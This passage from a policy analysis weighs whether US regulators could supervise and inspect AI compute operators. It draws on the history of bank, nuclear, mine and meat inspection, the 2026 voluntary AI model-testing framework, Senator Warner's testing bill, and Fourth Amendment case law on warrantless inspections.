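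Neither the payment view nor the outsourcing view explains the next few decades well. Conti-Brown and Vanatta found that by the 1870s few examination reports dealt specifically with notes. Examiners wrote about the president's finances, the cashier's competence, the quality of the loans and even the doors of the safe. By the early 1880s issuing notes was no longer profitable, and banks made their money from deposits. For each dollar of currency in circulation there were $1.70 of deposits in 1867 and about $5 in 1890. The federal government did not insure those deposits, and the Comptroller had no money to lend in a panic. National banks were getting much less from the federal government than before, but federal examinations continued.

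Conti-Brown and Vanatta see this as evidence against Menand. If examiners hardly looked at the currency, protecting it cannot have been their main purpose for long. Menand answers that deposits are money too, as New York's bank commissioners had recognized in 1831. That is sound economics, but it makes the outsourcing view hard to test, because almost any loan a bank makes then counts as public work. Menand also has to account for state banks, which created deposits too but were outside federal supervision before 1913. He attributes this to a mistake by Congress, which had overlooked that checks could take the place of notes.

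The payment view has trouble explaining why supervision continued, but it better explains which banks submitted to supervision. As deposits replaced notes, a national charter lost much of its advantage, and bankers could seek lighter regulation from the states. The number of state banks rose again in the late 1880s and 1890s. In 1900 Congress lowered the capital requirement for national banks, a change Calomiris counts among its responses to this competition.

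### The Federal Reserve and deposit insurance

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 followed the panic of 1907. Lawrence Murray, who became Comptroller soon after the panic, told Congress that he wanted real powers so he would no longer be "a common scold". The act went further and created an institution with money to lend. The act also created a new kind of examiner. In 1918 the Fed's Board wrote that the main purpose of its examinations was to get more detailed information about credits, since the regional Reserve Banks needed to know whether the loans that banks brought to the discount window were sound. The Reserve Banks of Atlanta and San Francisco designed special forms for citrus growers.

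Some scholars explain all bank supervision as a lender checking on its borrowers. Menand has a good counterexample in the Federal Home Loan Banks, which take much greater risks in their dealings with banks than the Fed does but have no supervisory powers.

State banks could choose whether to join the Federal Reserve System, and most declined. Calomiris explains that they found the Fed's rules too burdensome and could get at least part of the benefit of the discount window indirectly. We would expect this if banks accept supervision in exchange for privileges.

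Federal deposit insurance was harder to turn down. Congress created it in 1933, after a wave of bank failures, and made supervision a condition of the insurance for state banks as well as national ones. Senator Carter Glass stated the payment view plainly in 1935 when he said that the FDIC could take reckless banks and "dismiss them from the privileges of the Corporation".

Yet the same crisis supplies some of Menand's best evidence. Economists at the University of Chicago were urging the government to take money creation away from private banks altogether. President Roosevelt rejected that idea, but he planned to tell a meeting of bankers in 1934 that they were "the agents of government itself", though the line was not in the speech he gave.

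Conti-Brown and Vanatta see 1933 as the year the government openly accepted the risk it had been managing. Until then shareholders had carried more of that risk, since they could lose their investment in a failed national bank and then owe as much again. In 1881 Comptroller John Jay Knox had insisted that examining a bank did not make the government responsible for its management or its depositors' money, a position that became untenable once the government insured deposits.

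On this record, the charter bargain explains which banks came under federal supervision better than it explains why officials wanted to supervise them. State banks tended to stay out of the federal system when it offered them little, and to join when it offered more or when Congress taxed the alternative. But the officials who examined banks usually talked about the danger to noteholders, depositors and trade, and they kept examining banks for decades when the privileges were small.

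### What each view implies for compute

If special supervision is owed only in return for a government benefit, a compute operator owes none until it receives one. Banking history suggests that the benefit should be hard to get secondhand. An operator that could rent export-controlled chips from a supervised rival might stay outside the system, like the state banks that used the discount window through other banks. A modest benefit may also fail to draw operators in unless staying outside is costly, as it was for state banks after 1865.

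The outsourcing view looks the least promising. Operators run machines for paying customers, the Constitution does not reserve computation to Congress, and renting out a chip does not dilute anything the government issues. Menand argues that banks help govern economic life because they decide, through lending, which projects get labor and materials. Operators could be said to govern in a similar way, since they help decide who can build advanced AI. But landowners, oil companies and anyone else who controls a scarce resource have this sort of power too, and it does not make them government contractors.

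A better reply is that the government could delegate a public task to operators. The case for supervising contractors was never only about money. Van Buren modelled the Safety Fund's commissioners on officials who already supervised New York's turnpike companies, which held the state's power to take private land for their roads. In 1806 the legislature let those officials give the companies written orders, although the jurist James Kent objected that this was an arbitrary power over private property.

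Egan and Heim proposed requiring operators to verify their customers and report suspicious ones. If Congress imposed that requirement, operators would be doing police work for the government, and officials could reasonably check how well they did it. The argument is somewhat circular, since the government would first have to impose the duty that justifies the inspection. It would also support only limited access. Supervisors could ask to see customer records and the systems that flag large workloads, but they would have no obvious grounds to examine an operator's finances or its own research.

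On the harm view, a risk to others is enough to justify supervision, even if the operator has no privilege or public power. Thieves who stole a model's weights from a data center, or a customer who trained a dangerous model there unnoticed, could hurt people who had never dealt with the operator. If the damage exceeded what the operator could pay, the victims or the public would bear the rest, much as they do when a bank fails. Moral hazard matters less than it does in banking because no federal insurance covers an operator's debts.

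Still, many companies can hurt strangers, and most of them face rules and lawsuits rather than resident examiners. Tarullo's argument supports supervision only where outsiders cannot measure the risk and managers can raise it without breaking a rule. Disguised training runs fit that test, and Wills's conditions for supervision, better than chip inventories do. A bank's risks also come largely from loans it chose to make, whereas many of an operator's come from what its customers do, so an examiner would often be judging how carefully the operator watches its customers.

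Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Tarullo thinks today's capital rules contain a rough answer for banks, and that supervisors should protect it. In the 1960s there were few such rules, and examiners decided case by case, probably without analyzing the question as a whole. The first supervisors of compute would be in a similar position, but they wouldn't have a century of failures to learn from.

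## How has supervision fared where the privileges were small or absent?

Even if the risk of harm justifies supervising companies that get nothing from the government, the supervision still has to survive those companies' objections. American regulators have tried to supervise such companies several times. Some firms left, sued or waited for a friendlier administration, while in other industries inspections have continued for generations. Several things usually changed at once in these cases, so each outcome has more than one possible explanation.

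### Banks that left the Federal Reserve System

State banks can still choose whether to join the Federal Reserve System, while national banks must belong. In *Dual Banking*, a study from the 1960s, Redford found no other American industry in which firms could pick their regulator this way, and called the arrangement an "abdication of government's positive power". About two-thirds of banks had state charters in 1964. A national bank could also leave the System by switching to a state charter.

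Members of the Federal Reserve System had to keep part of their deposits as cash or in a Fed account that paid no interest, while many states let other banks hold some of their reserves in assets that earned a return. A member with $100 million of deposits and a 10 percent requirement would forgo $400,000 a year in interest when rates were 4 percent and $1 million when they were 10 percent. Rates climbed steeply in the 1970s, and hundreds of banks left the System. Members' share of commercial bank deposits fell from roughly 80 percent in 1970 to about 70 percent by the end of the decade.

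Dislike of examiners probably had little to do with banks leaving the Fed, because a bank that left still faced state examiners and, if it had deposit insurance, FDIC examiners. The departures show that banks weigh all the benefits and burdens of membership, and that a benefit that outweighs the burdens in one decade may not in the next.

The Fed worried that it was losing control of the money supply. It proposed paying interest on reserves, which would have made membership more attractive but left less money for the Treasury. Congress relied mostly on compulsion instead. The Monetary Control Act of 1980 applied the Fed's reserve requirements to all banks and similar institutions that took deposits, whether or not they were members. It also reduced the requirements for most members and opened the discount window and the Fed's payment services to nonmembers.

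Redford had argued that Congress could make Federal Reserve membership compulsory. Congress never did, and most state banks still do not belong. It made only the reserve requirement universal and left the FDIC to supervise nonmembers. A law on compute could likewise require every large operator to report its chips and limit closer examination to those that want a benefit.

### The SEC's program for investment banks

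In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered investment banks an explicit exchange. If a parent company let SEC staff examine the entire group, its brokerage could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed, which usually gave a lower figure than the standard formula. The SEC already oversaw the banks' brokerage subsidiaries but had no general authority over the parent companies, which held much of the risk. The European Union was about to require foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a supervisor for the whole group. American investment banks had none, and the SEC volunteered to take that role. By the end of 2005 Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley had all joined.

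The program lasted four years. In March 2008 Bear Stearns's pool of liquid assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in three days, and JPMorgan Chase bought the firm with the Fed's help. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, as Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. On September 26 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program. He said the crisis had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", and pointed out that the firms could opt in or out.

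That explanation is too simple, since none of the five had opted out before the crisis. The SEC's inspector general found that staff knew about Bear Stearns's heavy concentration in mortgage securities and did little about it. Perhaps they hesitated because the firm could opt out, or perhaps they were too few and too inexperienced. Critics also blamed the easier capital rules for a surge in borrowing, although some of the firms had been about as indebted in the late 1990s. Bear Stearns met its capital requirement until the end, but it had no lender that would keep lending when everyone else stopped.

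Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sought such a lender. On September 21, as creditors pulled back, the Fed let both become bank holding companies, which own banks and are supervised by the Fed. The Fed had lent to investment banks since March, but only under a temporary emergency program. Becoming bank holding companies gave the two firms' banking subsidiaries lasting access to the discount window and made it easier to build up insured deposits.

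This episode is the strongest support for the charter bargain in this history, because two powerful firms volunteered for much closer supervision within days of needing a public privilege they had done without for years. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made that decision hard to reverse. Large bank holding companies that had taken federal rescue money would stay under Fed supervision even if they gave up their banks, unless a council of regulators released them.

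### Four companies the government chose

The same act created that council, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary leads. The council could place a nonbank company under Fed supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. In 2013 it designated the insurers AIG and Prudential, along with GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. It added the insurer MetLife in December 2014. Designation did not give the four companies insured deposits or access to the discount window.

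Some critics thought designation would amount to a privilege, because investors would assume that the government would rescue any company it had called too important to fail. MetLife evidently didn't value the privilege. In early 2013, before its designation, it sold its small deposit business and stopped being a bank holding company, which freed it from Fed supervision. It sued when the council brought it back under that supervision.

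MetLife won its case in March 2016. Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge, found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, although the council's own published guidance called for this, and had not explained the departure. She also found that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018.

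GE Capital's parent announced in 2015 that it would sell most of the finance business, and the council released GE Capital in June 2016 because it had cut its assets by more than half. The council released AIG, which had also shrunk a great deal since the financial crisis, in September 2017 on a divided vote. It released Prudential in October 2018, though Prudential had not made cuts like GE Capital's, and was then supervising no companies through this power.

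The companies wanted to leave because designation brought them no benefit, and the way the council made its decisions allowed them to. It had to justify each designation separately, which gave every company its own case to argue, and it had to review its decisions every year under whichever party held power. GE Capital's exit was arguably a success, since the company had become smaller, with less short-term debt, and so posed less danger. A statute that covered every compute operator above a given size would be harder to challenge in court than a list of names, although operators near the threshold could still shrink or split up to avoid it.

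### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law against both banks and nonbanks. The CFPB can examine mortgage lenders, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. In other markets it must first issue a rule defining which companies are large enough to examine. In November 2024 it issued one for payment apps that handled at least 50 million transactions a year. The CFPB expected the rule to cover seven nonbank companies, which together handled about 13 billion transactions.

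The companies already had to obey consumer law, and the CFPB could already sue them. The rule would mainly have let examiners look at their records and systems before anyone had shown a violation. It took effect on January 9, 2025. Congress repealed it by narrow votes in both houses, and President Trump signed the repeal on May 9 of that year. Because Congress used the Congressional Review Act, the CFPB cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

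The rest of the CFPB's supervision has also shrunk. In April 2025 its leaders told staff to cut examinations by half and concentrate on banks again. They also tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees, but lawsuits delayed the dismissals. That July, Congress lowered the cap on what the CFPB could draw from the Fed by almost half. The administration then argued that the Fed had no earnings from which to pay the CFPB. A judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and the CFPB requested $145 million in January 2026.

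Payment apps probably escaped supervision more because of hostility to the CFPB than because the government had given them no privileges. The CFPB cut its examinations of banks too, and large banks have every privilege described earlier. The privileges may still matter in one respect, because banks have other federal supervisors who watch over the insurance fund and the Fed's loans. When the CFPB withdrew, large payment companies lost the only federal agency that might have examined their treatment of consumers across the whole business.

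### Inspectors who stayed

Nuclear plants, mines and slaughterhouses have had federal inspectors for decades. These inspection regimes are useful comparisons, but looking only at regimes that lasted can make their shared features seem more important than they are.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it extended the program to every operating site, and it now normally keeps at least two inspectors at each. Plants must give them free office space and the same access as regular employees with the same clearance. A company cannot run a reactor without an NRC license. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

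The nuclear industry does receive a privilege, since Congress limits what plant owners must pay after an accident. But the owners also have their own reason to want strict inspection, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, including the careful ones. Months after Three Mile Island, the utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined.

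Mine operators get no comparable protection. When Congress created the federal Bureau of Mines in 1910, it expressly denied the bureau authority to inspect. In 1941 Congress let federal inspectors enter coal mines and publish their findings, but they could not order anyone to fix the hazards they found. In 1947 an explosion killed 111 miners at Centralia, Illinois, after inspectors had repeatedly warned about coal dust there. Congress gave inspectors limited enforcement powers in 1952, after another disaster, and much stronger ones in 1969, after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78.

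Today the law requires four full inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine. Inspectors arrive unannounced, need no warrant, and can immediately order miners out of a dangerous area. The miners' union campaigned for these laws and had members who would notice if inspections stopped. Coal mining deaths have fallen from more than 3,000 in 1907 to a few dozen or fewer in most recent years, although far fewer people now mine coal and machines do more of the work. Frequent inspection has not always prevented disasters. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people, although inspectors had cited the mine hundreds of times in the previous year.

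Meat inspection began partly as a service to the industry. Several European countries had banned American pork, and Congress authorized inspections in 1890 and 1891 to reopen those markets. The 1906 law that followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* required inspectors to check animals before and after slaughter in plants that sold across state lines. Large meatpackers could accept this, especially once Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay for it. The inspection mark reassured customers who had read about filthy packing plants, and smaller rivals had to meet the same standard.

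A federally inspected plant still cannot slaughter animals without an inspector present. In 2013, when automatic budget cuts threatened to send inspectors home without pay, the meat industry lobbied to keep them at work because plants would have had to close without them. Congress moved $55 million to keep the inspectors working. Banks seem unlikely to lobby that way for more examiners.

### Why some regimes lasted

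The record is easier to compare side by side.

| Regime | What firms received | How a firm could get out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed membership before 1980 | Discount window and free payment services | Choose a state charter | Many left, and Congress made reserves compulsory for all |
| SEC program | Easier capital rules and a supervisor acceptable to Europe | Withdraw | The SEC closed it after four years |
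| Council designation | No direct benefit | Sue, shrink or persuade the council | All four companies were out by October 2018 |
| CFPB payment-app rule | No direct benefit | Lobby for repeal | Congress repealed it after four months |
| Nuclear inspection | An operating license and limited liability | Close the plant | Residents at every site since Three Mile Island |
| Mine inspection | No direct benefit | Close the mine | Stronger after each major disaster |
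| Meat inspection | A mark required for interstate sales | Close, or sell only within some states | In place since 1906 |

Supervision can last without giving firms a benefit, as mine inspection has, and the SEC's program for investment banks failed even though it offered one. How easily firms can escape supervision seems to matter more. A coal company cannot move its seam to another jurisdiction, and a slaughterhouse cannot sell across state lines without the inspection mark. Banks, however, could switch charters, and investment banks could withdraw from the SEC's program.

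Data centers fall somewhere in between. A company cannot easily move a finished building and its power connection, but it can build the next one abroad, and customers can send some of their work there over the internet. Supervisors could therefore sustain inspection of existing sites more easily than inspection that discouraged new ones.

The payment-app rule was also compulsory, but that was not enough. Part of the difference is how much Congress wrote into the statute. The Mine Act fixes the number of inspections, so an administration that wants fewer has to ask Congress or openly neglect its duty, whereas the CFPB's leaders could halve examinations with a memo. Funding also matters. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, while the CFPB depends on a transfer that Congress had capped and the administration tried to stop.

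The older regimes also have supporters outside the agency, because miners, meat exporters and careful utilities all stand to lose if inspection lapses. Hardly anyone knew that the CFPB might examine their payment app, so few people missed the examinations. A compute supervisor would have the same trouble winning public support if its main achievement were preventing a secret training run that the public never heard about. Its most likely allies might be AI developers who want proof that the operators holding their weights are secure, much as foreign buyers wanted proof that American pork was safe.

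Inspectors also need the power to act when they find a problem. The federal mine inspectors of the 1940s could publish warnings but could not order miners out of a mine, and Congress had to revisit the subject after more people died. Each of the three older regimes gained strength after deaths, an accident or a public scandal, events that a legislature cannot plan.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

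The federal government's current arrangement for AI models is formally voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Section 3 told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

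Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they choose with officials. The order promises protection for trade secrets and says that it authorizes no mandatory license or permit. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that cooperated could not use it to hold officials to their side of the arrangement.

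On August 4 the White House presented the finished framework to leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it. The administration declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. These requirements look more like supervision than a test does, because they affect how a company works internally.

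Secrecy has reduced support for the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that smaller laboratories and those with open models feared customers would prefer "government-approved" products from the largest companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It suggests that federally funded research centers assess the tests, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. The framework was still not public on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it.

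Companies may still have good reasons to take part. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest. It advises looking at how this order empowers both the companies and the White House. Companies may also take part out of fear. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration allowed a broad launch in July.

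Critics of different political leanings concluded that the framework was not truly voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing regime in June, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only". They are probably right about the pressure, though it's hard to say how much each company would have done without it. The best comparison may be the SEC's program, which investment banks also joined partly to avoid something worse, and which lasted until the first real crisis. This framework could end sooner, since any president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's.

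The administration added a second set of promises in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal controls, independent audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the accord had no means of enforcement and that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute operators, are not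 among the six signatories.

### Senator Warner's bill

In August a group of senators asked the administration to work with them on something firmer, a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in statute, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, on July 21, which would make pre-release testing compulsory.

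The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and any software needed to run it. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would develop the tests that determine which models are covered, and developers would have to list those models in a public registry. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the NSA could not block a release or order changes and would only share nonbinding guidance. The bill doesn't say what happens if the NSA needs longer than 21 days.

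Developers would get no protection from lawsuits, no public money and no other privilege in return. The guidance might help them, since the NSA knows a great deal about how attackers work, but developers can already seek it under the executive order. A developer that refused access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the guidance. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, a small sum for companies that sign compute agreements worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer in a hurry might choose to pay it unless courts set the fine well above the minimum.

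S.5061 has made little progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) records its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker's page from August, showed no co-sponsors. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Warner would have to reintroduce it.

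If the bill did pass, it would be harder to undo than the executive order, and developers could not opt out. But the NSA would be in roughly the same position as the mine inspectors of 1941, able to go in and give warnings that a company could ignore. The bill also would not cover compute operators unless they released models themselves. A companion bill, S.5054, would make large data centers report their water and electricity use, among other things, but would not send anyone inside to count chips or ask about customers.

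## Could the US government inspect compute operators without offering a benefit?

Congress could probably require compute operators to report on their clusters and admit inspectors without giving them anything in return. The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In most industries, an inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but they disagree about how far the exception extends, especially when officials collect data continuously instead of visiting in person.

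### The default rule

The modern rules date from 1967, when the Supreme Court decided two cases about routine inspections. In *See v. City of Seattle*, a warehouse owner had been convicted for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that the Fourth Amendment protects commercial property too.

These warrants are easier to get than criminal search warrants. In the companion case, *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Court held that officials can get one by showing that they follow reasonable standards for choosing sites, such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building, even if they don't suspect a violation at that particular address.

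In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court applied the warrant rule to federal workplace-safety inspections. It objected that the statute gave inspectors in the field almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when, as the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024) recounts. The government argued that requiring warrants would remove the element of surprise. The Court replied that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the business, and that most businesses would let inspectors in without one.

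An agency that wants a company's records usually sends a subpoena, which the company can challenge in court before it faces a penalty. Los Angeles gave hotels no such chance when it required them to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must be able to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before handing over their registers. If police feared that a hotel would alter its register, they could guard the register until the hearing.

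### Closely regulated industries

The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant or a prior hearing in four industries.

| Case | Business | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Colonnade* (1970) | Caterer that served liquor | Officials had inspected liquor sellers without warrants since before the Fourth Amendment |
| *Biswell* (1972) | Gun dealer | Inspections had to be a surprise, and dealers knew about them when they accepted a license |
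| *Dewey* (1981) | Stone quarry | Mining is dangerous, and the Mine Act fixes the number of inspections |
| *Burger* (1987) | Automobile junkyard | Stolen parts pass through quickly, and New York had inspected junk shops for at least 140 years |

*Burger* turned these decisions into a test. A court first decides whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is, officials may inspect without a warrant on three conditions:

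- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute does the work of a warrant, by telling owners what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

The Court warned in *Patel* that this exception is narrow. Los Angeles pointed out that hotels need licenses, collect taxes and follow sanitary rules, but the Court answered that almost any business would qualify on that basis. It also noted that hotels pose no inherent danger to the public, unlike the industries in the earlier cases.

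A long history of inspection helps the government's case, but the Court has not required one. In *Dewey* the quarry's operator objected that federal regulation of quarries was only about fifteen years old. The Court thought it would be absurd to make the length of regulation decisive, because a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant. That remark is probably the best support in these cases for warrantless inspections of AI data centers.

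### Where government favors come in

The *Burger* test does not depend on whether a business has received anything from the government. *Biswell* comes closest to relying on a benefit, since the dealer had accepted a federal license. But the Court used the license to show that the dealer should have expected inspections, not that the dealer owed them in return. A license also does not make every inspection lawful. Kansas treats a kennel license as consent to inspection, but the Tenth Circuit let a kennel owner challenge both the inspections and that condition.

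The Supreme Court spoke of favors more directly in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to change how they sold salt, then demanded detailed reports on whether they had complied. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that corporations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, partly because the government lets them exist as corporations and trade across state lines. "Favors from government often carry with them an enhanced measure of regulation," he added.

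This resembles the charter bargain, except that nearly every large company, including a compute operator, already has these favors. Under the legal test in *Morton Salt*, the agency must have authority to ask, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be relevant. The test does not require the government to offer a benefit.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) applied the same reasoning to banks. The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and keep copies of customers' checks. The Court quoted Jackson's passage and rejected the banks' objection to the reports. It did not rely on deposit insurance or any other privilege specific to banks, and the reporting duty also covered currency dealers, which had no bank charter. The Court found that requiring banks to keep copies was not itself a search, because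 officials could get the copies only through ordinary legal process.

Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but wrote a separate opinion, which Justice Harry Blackmun joined. He warned that much broader reporting would raise a harder question because financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. The same concern has shaped most of the recent disputes.

### Kennels, fishing boats and hired cars

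*Johnson v. Smith* concerned a Kansas couple, one of whom trains other people's bird dogs at a kennel on their homestead. State inspectors arrive without notice, and the couple owes $200 if nobody makes the premises available within 30 minutes. A district court dismissed their case, but in June 2024 the Tenth Circuit revived the Fourth Amendment claim and sent it back for more evidence.

The court weighed four factors: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions do the same, and whether the industry would endanger the public if left alone. It considered boarding and training kennels separately from breeders and pet shops. Only nine states appeared to allow unannounced, warrantless routine inspections of such kennels, whereas 38 had laws like the one in *Burger*. Dog owners also watch over their own animals,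 so the need for inspectors was less obvious.

Federal courts of appeals have also disagreed about tracking boats. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), the Fifth Circuit ruled for charter-boat operators who challenged a federal requirement to carry devices that sent their boats' location to the government. According to the Tenth Circuit, the Fifth Circuit said the requirement "appears to be a search" and refused to treat charter boats as part of the commercial fishing industry. The danger of overfishing by commercial fleets did not make charter boats a closely regulated industry.

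Maine won a similar case in November 2025. Its rule requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a tracker whenever they are in the water, even on personal trips. The device records a moving boat's position every minute and a docked boat's every six hours, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition*. The data helps officials estimate lobster stocks and protect whales from fishing gear. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, argued that constant tracking went further than those goals required.

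The First Circuit rejected that argument in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). It read *Burger* as requiring the government to show that it needs to search without a warrant, but not to choose the least intrusive method. The tracking requirement also applies equally to every boat and leaves no decisions to an inspector, which helped Maine meet the condition that the rule be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

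*Thompson* is weaker support for tracking than it looks, because each side conceded an important point in the district court. Maine accepted that tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw the lobstermen's concession on appeal, but the First Circuit would not allow it. The court therefore never decided whether the industry was closely regulated, the question on which the charter boats had done well in the Fifth Circuit.

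The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on October 5, 2026. ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports that, according to the group that represented Thompson, about 1,200 Maine lobster fishermen can now expect to be tracked. But as in Custodia Bank's case, the refusal sets no national precedent. The Court hears a case only if at least four of the nine justices want to, and they may decline one that raises an important question because it is a poor case for deciding that question. Maine had urged them to decline Thompson's appeal for that reason, citing the concessions and an argument about physical trespass that Thompson had not raised in the First Circuit.

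*Thompson* therefore binds federal district courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico. Texas, which has some of the largest AI data centers, is in the Fifth Circuit. Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, is in the Fourth Circuit, where none of these rulings is binding.

The pending *Wheely* case is about bulk reports rather than a tracker. Wheely, a chauffeur company that advertises privacy, sued in February 2026 over a New York City requirement. Companies that dispatch black cars, limousines and liveries must send the city a monthly record of every trip, including the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. The records do not name passengers, but Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026) argues that anyone who has them could identify many of the passengers.

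Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on April 10 and also rejected a claim that the rules compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). By Wheely's account, she found that the hired-car business was closely regulated and that the rules passed the *Burger* test. She added that the rules would be lawful even if the business were not closely regulated, because a company could challenge them in state court before paying a penalty.

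Wheely has appealed to the Second Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports the appeal. The Chamber argues that a hearing is supposed to let a company contest the scope of a particular demand. If a regulation demands every record forever, a court can review only the regulation. It would also be circular to uphold the regulation because companies can sue over it. This is a good objection to McMahon's alternative ground, but it does not affect the ruling that the industry is closely regulated.

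Another judge in the same district, Paul Engelmayer, had ruled the other way on a similar demand. In January 2019 he temporarily blocked a New York City law requiring Airbnb and other home-sharing platforms to hand over data about their hosts every month. SDNY Blog reported that he thought the law too broad. EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019) quotes him as writing that before electronic storage, monthly demands for a whole industry's customer records "would have been unthinkable".

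### A quarterly report on clusters

Congress could probably use a statute alone to require every operator above a certain size to report each quarter how many advanced chips it has, where they are and how fast they can run. The reasoning in *Morton Salt* and *Shultz* supports this, because Congress could give an agency clear authority to ask, the figures are definite, and they are plainly relevant to a law about large clusters. The government would not need to show that data centers are closely regulated, because nobody would enter a building.

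The statute would be safer if operators could challenge the demand in court before fines began to accrue. It should also leave out most customer information. A count of chips reveals little about anyone's private affairs, but a quarterly list of every customer, with payment details, would be much closer to the Airbnb law. Forcing operators to disclose trade secrets could raise a separate question about whether the government owes them compensation.

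The First Amendment also limits what the government can make operators report, because it restricts compelled speech. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, concludes that courts would probably uphold a duty to report plain facts, such as how much computing power a customer used. They would look harder at a duty to say whether a customer's model could help criminals, since the operator may have no sound basis for judging that. The Commerce Department proposed something close to this in January 2024, in a draft rule requiring operators to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that could aid malicious hacking. The draft did not explain how operators could tell whether a model had that potential.

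### An unannounced visit

Congress could also authorize surprise inspections of data centers without offering a benefit, provided inspectors got a warrant when an operator refused. Under *Camara* and *Barlow's*, inspectors would not need evidence of wrongdoing to get the warrant. A plan to inspect every large site on a regular schedule, or to choose sites at random, would probably be enough. A judge could issue the warrant in advance, and the operator would learn of it when the inspectors arrived.

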